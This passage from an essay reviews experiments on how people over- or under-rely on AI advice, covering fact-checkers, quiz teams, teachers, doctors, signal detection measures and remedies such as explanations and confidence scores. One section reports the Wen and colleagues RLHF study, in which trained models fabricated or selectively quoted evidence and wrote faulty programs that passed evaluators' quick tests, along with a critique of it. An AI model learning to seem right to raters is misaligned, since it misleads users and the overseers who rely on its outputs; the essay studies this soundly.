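The baseline varies a lot, perhaps because asking people how confident they are encourages them to guess, but the fall is large in every experiment. It was just as large in the last one, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as it often does at the top of search results.

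People with AI also gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

In the paid groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so guessing made sense only for someone who was at least 50% sure. Payment made people ask the AI less often and improved the accuracy of those who had access to it. But in the experiment with reminders, paid participants with AI answered only 16% of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to only 8%. That works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for participants without AI.

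The Next Web compares that 8% with the 44% from the earlier experiment. The better comparison is with paid participants in the later experiment who didn't have AI. They declined 41% of questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot has been right about hundreds of ordinary facts has some reason to believe it about a turtle, and to stop saying "I don't know" once they think they know the answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right, in which case answering would often be the better choice. The drop in accuracy is harder to excuse, since some participants evidently gave up their own correct answers.

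Unlike the film experiments, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people looked anything up. Its 199 participants could use any source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Each participant answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants still over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot. Some checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too difficult for it, and others never felt a need to check. The decision to check depended more on what people already thought of chatbots than on the answer they were given. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but an ordinary web search was not. Participants earned ten pence per answer, right or wrong, so they had little reason to spend time checking.

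### Giving one's own evidence too much weight

Other experiments have found that people use good AI advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based collection in which about 65% were true. Next to each statement, people saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The experimenters had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true, and they explained this to the participants. People could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and found out after each statement whether they had been right.

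Participants were right 73.5% of the time. Always following the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time, so on average their own judgment seems to have made almost no difference. But this average combines two opposite results. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability, participants were right 62% of the time, whereas following the AI would have meant guessing. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

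In the second stage, new participants judged statements under several arrangements.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

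People without the estimate did only three or four points better than someone who called every statement true. The best results came from having the AI judge the statements it was confident about and people judge the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those remaining statements made no significant difference.

People who made too little of a confident estimate may have underestimated the AI's accuracy or overestimated the strength of their own evidence. The second error alone can lead them to reject good advice, even if they give the AI's estimate the right weight. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a participant finds evidence against it on the web. If her evidence and the AI's are independent, by Bayes' rule she should multiply the AI's odds by the strength of her own evidence. If her evidence deserves odds of 2 to 1 against,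 the combined odds are 4 × ½ = 2, and the statement is probably true (67%). If she treats the same evidence as 6 to 1 against, she gets 4 × ⅙ = ⅔, or a 40% chance, and judges the statement false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to each kind of evidence. Most participants' beliefs responded about as much as they should to the AI's estimates, but too much to their own information. Their overconfidence is also visible without a statistical model: 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. An earlier study on medical diagnosis, which Agarwal also worked on, found instead that people underestimated the AI, so which error people make may vary with the task or with who is doing it.

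The participants also relied on the AI by putting in less work when its rating was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on statements that it rated at 100% than on those it rated at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort did little harm. But it shows that people can search less when they have a machine's help, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulator, and then put too much trust in the little they have found.

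### Quiz players and their AI teammates

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates from a pool of 16, which other people had built for the tournament on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teams knew the AI teammates only by nickname and had to learn from experience which were good.

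In one part of each match, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly picked AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so the teams had more to gain from working with AI than they would on most tasks.

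When teams were wrong and could have adopted a correct AI answer, they failed to do so 3.9% of the time. They gave up their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that these players erred more towards under-reliance. The comparison is weak support for that, because they describe the 1.7% as a share of all the cases in which the team was right at first. In many of those cases, the AI teammates were probably right too and could not have misled anyone. Both rates are also very low, which is more striking than the difference between them.

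Teams did go wrong when an AI teammate agreed with their mistake. When one AI system repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to use the right answer 64.5% of the time. The players took the agreement as confirmation. Goldman's ratio explains why this was risky, since a second opinion adds little if it would have been the same whether or not the answer was right. The confidence scores hardly helped teams choose between the systems, and when teams went by them, they were right 52% of the time.

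Another part of the matches tested delegation when the team couldn't inspect the answer first. An AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the team, at the risk of losing points, unless the team had muted it beforehand. In one match, a question began by describing a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat. An AI teammate buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it.

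Muting was usually a good decision, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. Most of the mistakes were in the timing. Compared with a perfect policy worked out afterwards, 73% of the muting decisions came slightly too late. Another 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions, or half a match.

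### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Where the errors came from | Right without AI | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the time | Hidden instructions | 46% | Over-reliance |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly always | Questions chosen to cause errors | 28% | Over-reliance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 27% of the time | The model's own errors | 69% | Under-reliance |
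| Gor and colleagues | 41% of the time, for a random AI teammate | The systems' own errors on difficult questions | 43% | Slight under-reliance |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. In the worked example, the printer rejected helpful advice 9 times and followed harmful advice 6 times, so she mainly under-relied. Now suppose she uses a worse AI system and the numbers are reversed, so that only the AI is right in 10 cases and only she is right in 30. If she still adopts 70% of the helpful advice and resists 40% of the harmful advice, she rejects helpful advice 3 times and follows harmful advice 18 times. Her score falls from 80 alone to 69 with the AI. She treats advice as she did before, but an experimenter who counted her mistakes would now say that she over-relies.

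An experiment in which the AI is almost always wrong can't detect much under-reliance, even among stubborn people, because they get almost no helpful advice to reject. The results of Marcoccia and colleagues show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often people make mistakes with an AI system that is usually right.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A model usually makes more mistakes on some topics than on others, and a person who uses it for long enough can learn which. The quiz teams did learn. When their AI teammates disagreed and one was right, the teams chose the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later. Shaw and Nave assigned the chatbot's errors at random, so their participants had no pattern to learn, and each error was the most tempting wrong answer available. Their participants may therefore have looked more gullible than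 they would with a chatbot that made its own mistakes.

People also seem to defer most when they have no answer of their own. The quiz teams were hard to mislead when they knew something, but they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time when they had no answer or weren't confident in it. The fact-checkers had usually looked something up, or said they had, so they had evidence of their own to overrate. Similarly, operators in Lee and Moray's juice plant took manual control when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. The shop owner has no opinion about carve-outs to compare with the AI's draft, so she is closer to a quiz team without an answer than to a fact-checker.

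The form of the advice may matter too. The fact-checkers saw a number such as 70%, which shows that the AI may be wrong, whereas the puzzle chatbot gave a definite answer with reasons. No one varied the form of the advice alone, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the other factors.

Financial incentives reduced over-reliance in both experiments that varied them, but did not eliminate it. The sums were small, and larger ones might do more. Incentives also do little to correct overconfidence, because people who are sure of their own evidence think they are already earning as much as they can. The fact-checkers had 35 cents at stake on each statement and still gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight.

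Feedback may be more important than the payments. The fact-checkers and the quiz teams kept finding out whether they had been right, and neither group over-relied much. People in the first puzzle experiment and the film experiments got no such feedback. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that feedback was the reason, but the third puzzle experiment also supports that explanation.

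As AI systems improve, people who treat advice as they do now will make fewer mistakes by following it, and a larger share of their mistakes will come from rejecting it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o as the fact-checker with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best way of dividing the statements between the AI and people would still give people a substantial share, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate applies to short factual statements with known answers, checked by people who are paid a few cents for each. Someone with expertise in the subject would contribute more.

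## Experiments on who notices faults in AI work

The quiz players were hard to mislead about subjects they knew, so a contracts lawyer should be more likely than the shop owner to notice the missing carve-outs. Researchers have tested this idea with teachers, scientists and doctors, usually by planting errors in AI output and seeing how people respond. Knowing a field generally helps, but experts still miss many faults, including some that they are no more likely to notice than anyone else.

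### Discriminating and objecting

A checker who flags few errors may be unable to see them, or may suspect many of them but hesitate to object. The catch rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A checker who becomes more suspicious also catches more errors but raises more false alarms, without judging the work any better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, to separate the ability to spot errors from the willingness to object.

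The theory assumes that each output gives the checker an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faults look innocent and some correct work looks odd. The checker objects when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the two rates are enough to calculate two measures:

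d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how well the checker can tell faulty work from sound work. The second, c (the "criterion"), measures how reluctant the checker is to object. It is zero for someone with no bias towards objecting or accepting, and positive for someone who tends to accept work.

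The baker, who flagged 10% of faulty contracts and 10% of sound ones, has a d′ of zero. The printer flagged 60% of faulty contracts and about 4% of sound ones, so her d′ is about 2 and her criterion is about 0.7.

### Teachers checking an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They recruited 12 experts, defined as people with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 usable planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that they had changed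 some of its scores.

The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts were as reluctant to object as the printer but much worse at telling good from bad. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

Whether they were too reluctant depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. A checker should object when her impression is more typical of faulty work than of sound work by at least this factor:

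(sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fault)

The experiment had 80 correct scores and 26 planted errors, so the factor is about 3 if both mistakes are equally bad. The experts' two rates imply that they objected at a factor of a little over 2, so they were slightly readier to object than that would justify, even though they missed more than half of the errors. The table shows what the theory predicts for a different threshold or ability.

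| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The experts as they were | 44% | 10% |
| Same ability, leaning neither way | 71% | 29% |
| Same ability, best threshold if a missed fault costs ten times as much as a false alarm | 95% | 68% |
| Twice the d′, same false-alarm rate | 84% | 10% |

If missing a fault would do serious harm, checkers with this level of ability can protect themselves only by also objecting to most of the correct output. They would then gain little from using the AI.

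The experts rarely changed their own scores, whether or not they agreed with the AI's. They revised 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping their score was often the right response to a planted error, since they had recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's. But they also improved little when the AI was right, even though they mostly agreed with it. Excluding the cases with altered AI scores, their average error fell only from 0.87 points in their first ratings to 0.73 in their second. Some of that improvement may have come from rating the same video twice.

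Detecting a fault is therefore a separate step from correcting it, and a high catch rate doesn't guarantee that the work gets corrected. The shop owner might sense that the liability clause is odd but sign anyway because she has no better wording.

The 44% catch rate may overstate how well the experts catch errors, because Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors that could not be verified from the video alone. One biology video contained an error of this kind that had not been planted: the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Their expertise was in teaching, and most probably knew little about meiosis. On the other hand, one researcher decided the correct scores, partly on the basis of the AI's comments, and the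 experts' first ratings agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the "missed" errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

### What scientists and a developer each noticed

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists asked an AI system 68 questions about their own papers. The scientists and a specialist in language models then separately labelled what they noticed in the answers.

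The scientists and the developer used 49 different labels. They had 20 in common, the scientists alone used another 15, and the developer alone used the other 14. For example, the scientists noticed that one answer misrepresented the order in which engineers had tested a set of microphones, while the developer noted only that details were missing. Another answer explained "BVI noise" as a "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and went on to discuss the wrong physics. A reader from another field would have had little reason to doubt it. The developer paid more attention to how the system had extracted and processed information.

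The count overstates how evenly matched the two sides were, because there was only one developer and some of the scientists' labels, such as "accurate", did not describe errors. But it suggests that experts and developers look for different things, so replacing one with the other would mean missing some errors and catching others.

In a second stage, ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, read answers about their own papers and commented aloud. All ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted something they had written. Only one noticed invented details in a citation, and that was because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. The researchers then gave the scientists a list of specific faults to look for. Eight then found faulty citations according to the paper's table, though its text mentions only five. Seeing the answers for a second time may also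 have helped.

The system used a small, older model, so these results are little evidence of how often current models invent citations, but they are better evidence of where experts look for faults. Checking whether a citation exists takes no scientific training, but a reader has to think of doing it, and the scientists were focused on the science. A layperson with a good checklist might catch more faults of this kind than an expert without one.

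### Doctors given faulty advice

Medicine has the most experiments on experts who receive wrong advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

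Physicians who received AI recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That figure averages all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the drop in the affected cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect good advice that the first group did not receive, and the trial can't show that these physicians would have done better alone.

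Two studies of breast imaging compared doctors with different amounts of experience, with different results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The table shows how often each group rated the mammograms correctly in the first experiment and chose the correct next step for the patient in the second.

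| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early in training | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman: late in training | 91% | 89% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the senior trainees almost completely and the very experienced radiologists only in part. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The trainees read text that already stated what the scans showed, so those who knew what the findings meant could work out the answer without the AI. The AI's wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, and about half of the estimates each trainee saw were wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, after ten cases in which the system had never failed. With only ten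 trainees in each group, luck may also partly explain why the seniors were almost never misled.

The trainees' confidence in the AI again shows that people can notice a fault without correcting it. On a five-point scale, senior trainees typically gave the AI's correct estimates a 5 and its wrong ones a 1, while junior trainees gave them a 4 and a 3. The junior trainees had some sense that the wrong estimates were worse, but it was too weak to stop their accuracy from falling by 32 points.

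### When medical knowledge does not help

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug so that medical knowledge would give doctors no advantage. In two experiments, 105 and 118 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

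| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, labelled low sensitivity | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, labelled highly sensitive | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating, labelled low sensitivity | 51 | 47 |

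In both experiments, the doctors rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, they also thought a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, so doctors seem to have done no better than the public on this task, though nobody compared the two groups directly.

Acting on the label helped to hide the error. In the second experiment, a typical doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The same doctor treated 11 of the others and saw about 8 recover. Someone who counts recoveries after treatment will conclude that the drug works better in the first group. The right comparison is between treated and untreated patients, but the "highly sensitive" group had only six or seven untreated patients. The operators who stopped using an automatic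 controller similarly stopped learning about it.

The doctors' error was partly excusable, because their training hadn't covered this disease and medicine teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. But they had all the evidence they needed to rate the drug correctly. They lacked a habit of comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and expertise in a subject doesn't automatically include knowing how to test claims about it. The experiments don't show that AI labels are especially persuasive, since no group received the labels from a human source.

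### Why wrong output can grow more convincing

As AI systems improve, the people who check them may catch a smaller share of the errors without becoming any worse at checking. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which she catches 30%. She catches 78 of the 100. A new version makes only 5 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones, because developers find obvious errors easier to remove. At the same rates, she catches 9 of the 20, or 45%. Fewer errors get past her, 11 instead of 22, but anyone who relies on her old catch rate will overestimate the share she now catches.

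Training might also make errors more persuasive. Developers often train a language model by collecting people's ratings of its answers, building a second model that predicts the ratings, and rewarding the answers that this second model scores highly. An answer can score well by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what such training did to human checkers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the method.)

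Researchers trained small models, old by current standards, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their output more often. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. They misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, which is worse than chance, so they had not merely become more lenient. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually tried.

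In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in how the original study trained its models. On the reading task, the model that supplied the rewards was not given the story, so it could not determine which answers were right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that rewarding approval can in principle teach a model to mislead.

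Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique. They wrote that many companies also cut texts short in training, and that real evaluators do not have time to check an answer against a long document.

Given the criticism, the 2024 result is poor evidence about ordinary training, but it is good evidence that models can learn to persuade when whatever rewards them cannot check the facts. In the repeated experiment, accuracy improved once the source of the reward could check them. This supports Wentworth's warning about training models on the ratings of non-experts.

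Features meant to help people check AI answers can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each one supported its answer. When they rated at least one source as supportive, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they rated none as supportive. But physicians who had been right resisted its wrong answer only 35% of the time with a supportive source, compared with 92% without one.

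In signal detection terms, the supporting citations mainly made the physicians less ready to object. That helped here because the model was usually right. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so answers with support may have differed in other ways. Still, checking a source, as careful readers are supposed to do, seems to have made these physicians more likely to accept wrong answers that passed the check.

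### Whether people know how well they judge

People who judge AI output poorly may not realize they need help, because confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right. They felt somewhat more confident with the system than without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

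The film experiments found a much larger effect in the general public, whose confidence more than doubled while their accuracy fell. An AI answer can make people feel they know something when they don't, which removes their usual reason for checking. These experiments measured confidence in particular answers. People's estimates of how many AI errors they would catch could be more or less accurate than that confidence.

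Opinions about AI are also a poor guide to who notices its faults. In the first of the two experiments with the invented drug, doctors who considered the AI reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than doctors who doubted it. Familiarity with technology may not help much either. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that people familiar with technology still found false medical information from AI credible.

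The senior trainee radiologists trusted the AI's good estimates more than its bad ones. They knew enough to work out the answer themselves and could compare it with the AI's.

### Testing judgement as a skill

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can judge AI work, so an employer who wants to know has to test them. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 "AI literacy" scales, only three of which asked people to perform a task. The others relied on self-reports. Peh and colleagues propose work-sample tests, in which candidates do realistic tasks with a live AI system.

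The AI may then pass the test for them. Peh and colleagues call the chance that a candidate without the skill can pass by some cheap method, such as pasting in the question and sending back the reply, the "AI floor". The chance of passing a question is then

floor + (1 − floor) × chance that the candidate has the skill for it

If the floor is 50%, a candidate with no skill passes half the time, and one with a 40% chance of being able to do the task passes 70% of the time. The gap between them is 20 points, compared with 40 on a question without a floor. Luck also adds noise, so a test with this floor needs about three times as many questions to be as precise as one without it.

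Test designers can measure the floor, meaning the success rate of low-effort methods, by running those methods many times before giving the test. Even if the AI fails every time, five runs show only that the floor is probably below 45%, and lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 failed runs. Designers also have to repeat the runs whenever the model changes. In about 700 trial runs, a current model handled many of the traps that usually make a task hard. When given a source document and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A question that lets candidates delegate this checking measures the AI's ability to check rather than the candidate's.

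Peh and colleagues therefore add questions about the work candidates have just handed in, to be answered with the AI switched off. Someone who can't say what a contract provides has probably not checked it. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test.

For questions about checking, a program inserts errors into the AI's draft, because the model refused to state falsehoods when told to. The draft must also include statements that are surprising but true. Suppose it contains ten errors and ten of these true statements, and three candidates mark what they think is wrong. The last column uses slightly adjusted rates, as is usual, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%.

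| Candidate | Errors caught | True statements marked wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.6 |
| Trusting | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.2 |

A test that counted only the errors caught would give the top score to a candidate who flagged every statement, even though doing so takes no judgement. It would also teach people to be suspicious of everything, so at work they would reject good output and waste the time of whoever had to redo it. Peh and colleagues avoid this by requiring candidates both to catch the errors and to leave the correct statements alone.

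The test's developers are making it as a commercial product and have so far tried its scoring only on simulated candidates. Of 155 simulated candidates that simply copied the AI's answer, one passed. Nobody yet knows whether people who pass do better at their jobs.

One reason for doubt is that errors are far more common in such a test than in most real work. When half of the statements are false, mild suspicion is enough reason to object. If only one in a hundred is false and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a checker should object only when the signs of error are at least 99 times as likely to appear in a false statement as in a true one. A candidate's d′ may carry over to the job, but the threshold for objecting that earned a good score on the test could produce many false alarms at work.

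## Experiments on helping people rely on AI more accurately

Few employers can hire only people who would pass such a test, so researchers have tried to improve the judgement of whoever does the checking. They have changed what people see next to an AI answer, when they see it and what they know about the system beforehand. Most of these remedies target over-reliance, but a remedy improves judgement only if it raises d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculating d′ requires knowing both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

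### Explanations

An explanation can help people check an AI system's answer, for example by highlighting the words that led it to label a book review negative, so that a reader can see whether they are critical. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that included labeling beer and book reviews as positive or negative. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose.

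Many current models display some of their reasoning, the text they produce before answering. This text often contains doubts and corrections, so it might give readers better warning than an explanation written to justify a conclusion. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. A hidden formula determined which candidates they should hire. Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

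In the first 20 rounds, participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI never had this rating.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
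| Agreed with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for a loss of two or three points out of 18. Some of the loss may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds. But people who knew the AI lacked the most important rating still deferred to it more after reading its reasoning. Reading more carefully would not have helped, since the AI could not mention a rating it had never seen. The shop owner would have the same trouble with an explanation of her contract that covered every clause in it but left out the carve-outs.

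Explanations can work better for readers who are able to test them. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on a language model's advice more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to compare with the findings than a list does.

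This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), that explanations protect people from wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile. An explanation that argues for an answer without making it easier to check mainly gives the reader another reason to agree.

### Evidence next to the answer

Another way to make checking easier is to show people the documents behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants chose between using the verdict and asking for more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

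One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. According to one of the documents, the claim came from a distorted quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader can see that this supports the AI's verdict without knowing any engineering.

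Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. These rates were about the same whether they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or neither. Over-reliance was far lower than in the film experiments, but this doesn't prove that the documents reduced it, because every group had them. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, which made it easy to be cautious.

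The experiment gives better evidence that people will read documents if they are close at hand. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite a study that provided links to outside sources, where people clicked at least one link only 22 to 28% of the time. Explanations replaced some of this reading. People shown an explanation opened all the documents less often (55 to 57%) than people without one (83%), though both groups judged the verdicts about equally well.

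The researchers chose the documents and described them to participants as reasonably reliable, whereas a chatbot chooses its own sources. The physicians in an earlier experiment were easier to mislead when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Some of Warren's participants also took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, although the documents did not name their sources.

### Confidence scores, track records and withheld answers

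A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Warren and colleagues deliberately gave right and wrong verdicts the same mix of high and low certainty, so the score was useless as a guide. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Most designers would want people to respond to the score this way, but here it could only mislead them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that, in a different task, displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow its right suggestions and reject its wrong ones.

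Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested two signals together. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families.

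Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more errors, accepted more sound advice or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, although only the traffic light could point to a particular error.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of a general accuracy figure on its own. They gave 545 people transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. Some participants were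 told how many the AI got right before they decided whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI, score hidden | Switched to AI, score disclosed | Final guess right, score hidden | Final guess right, score disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
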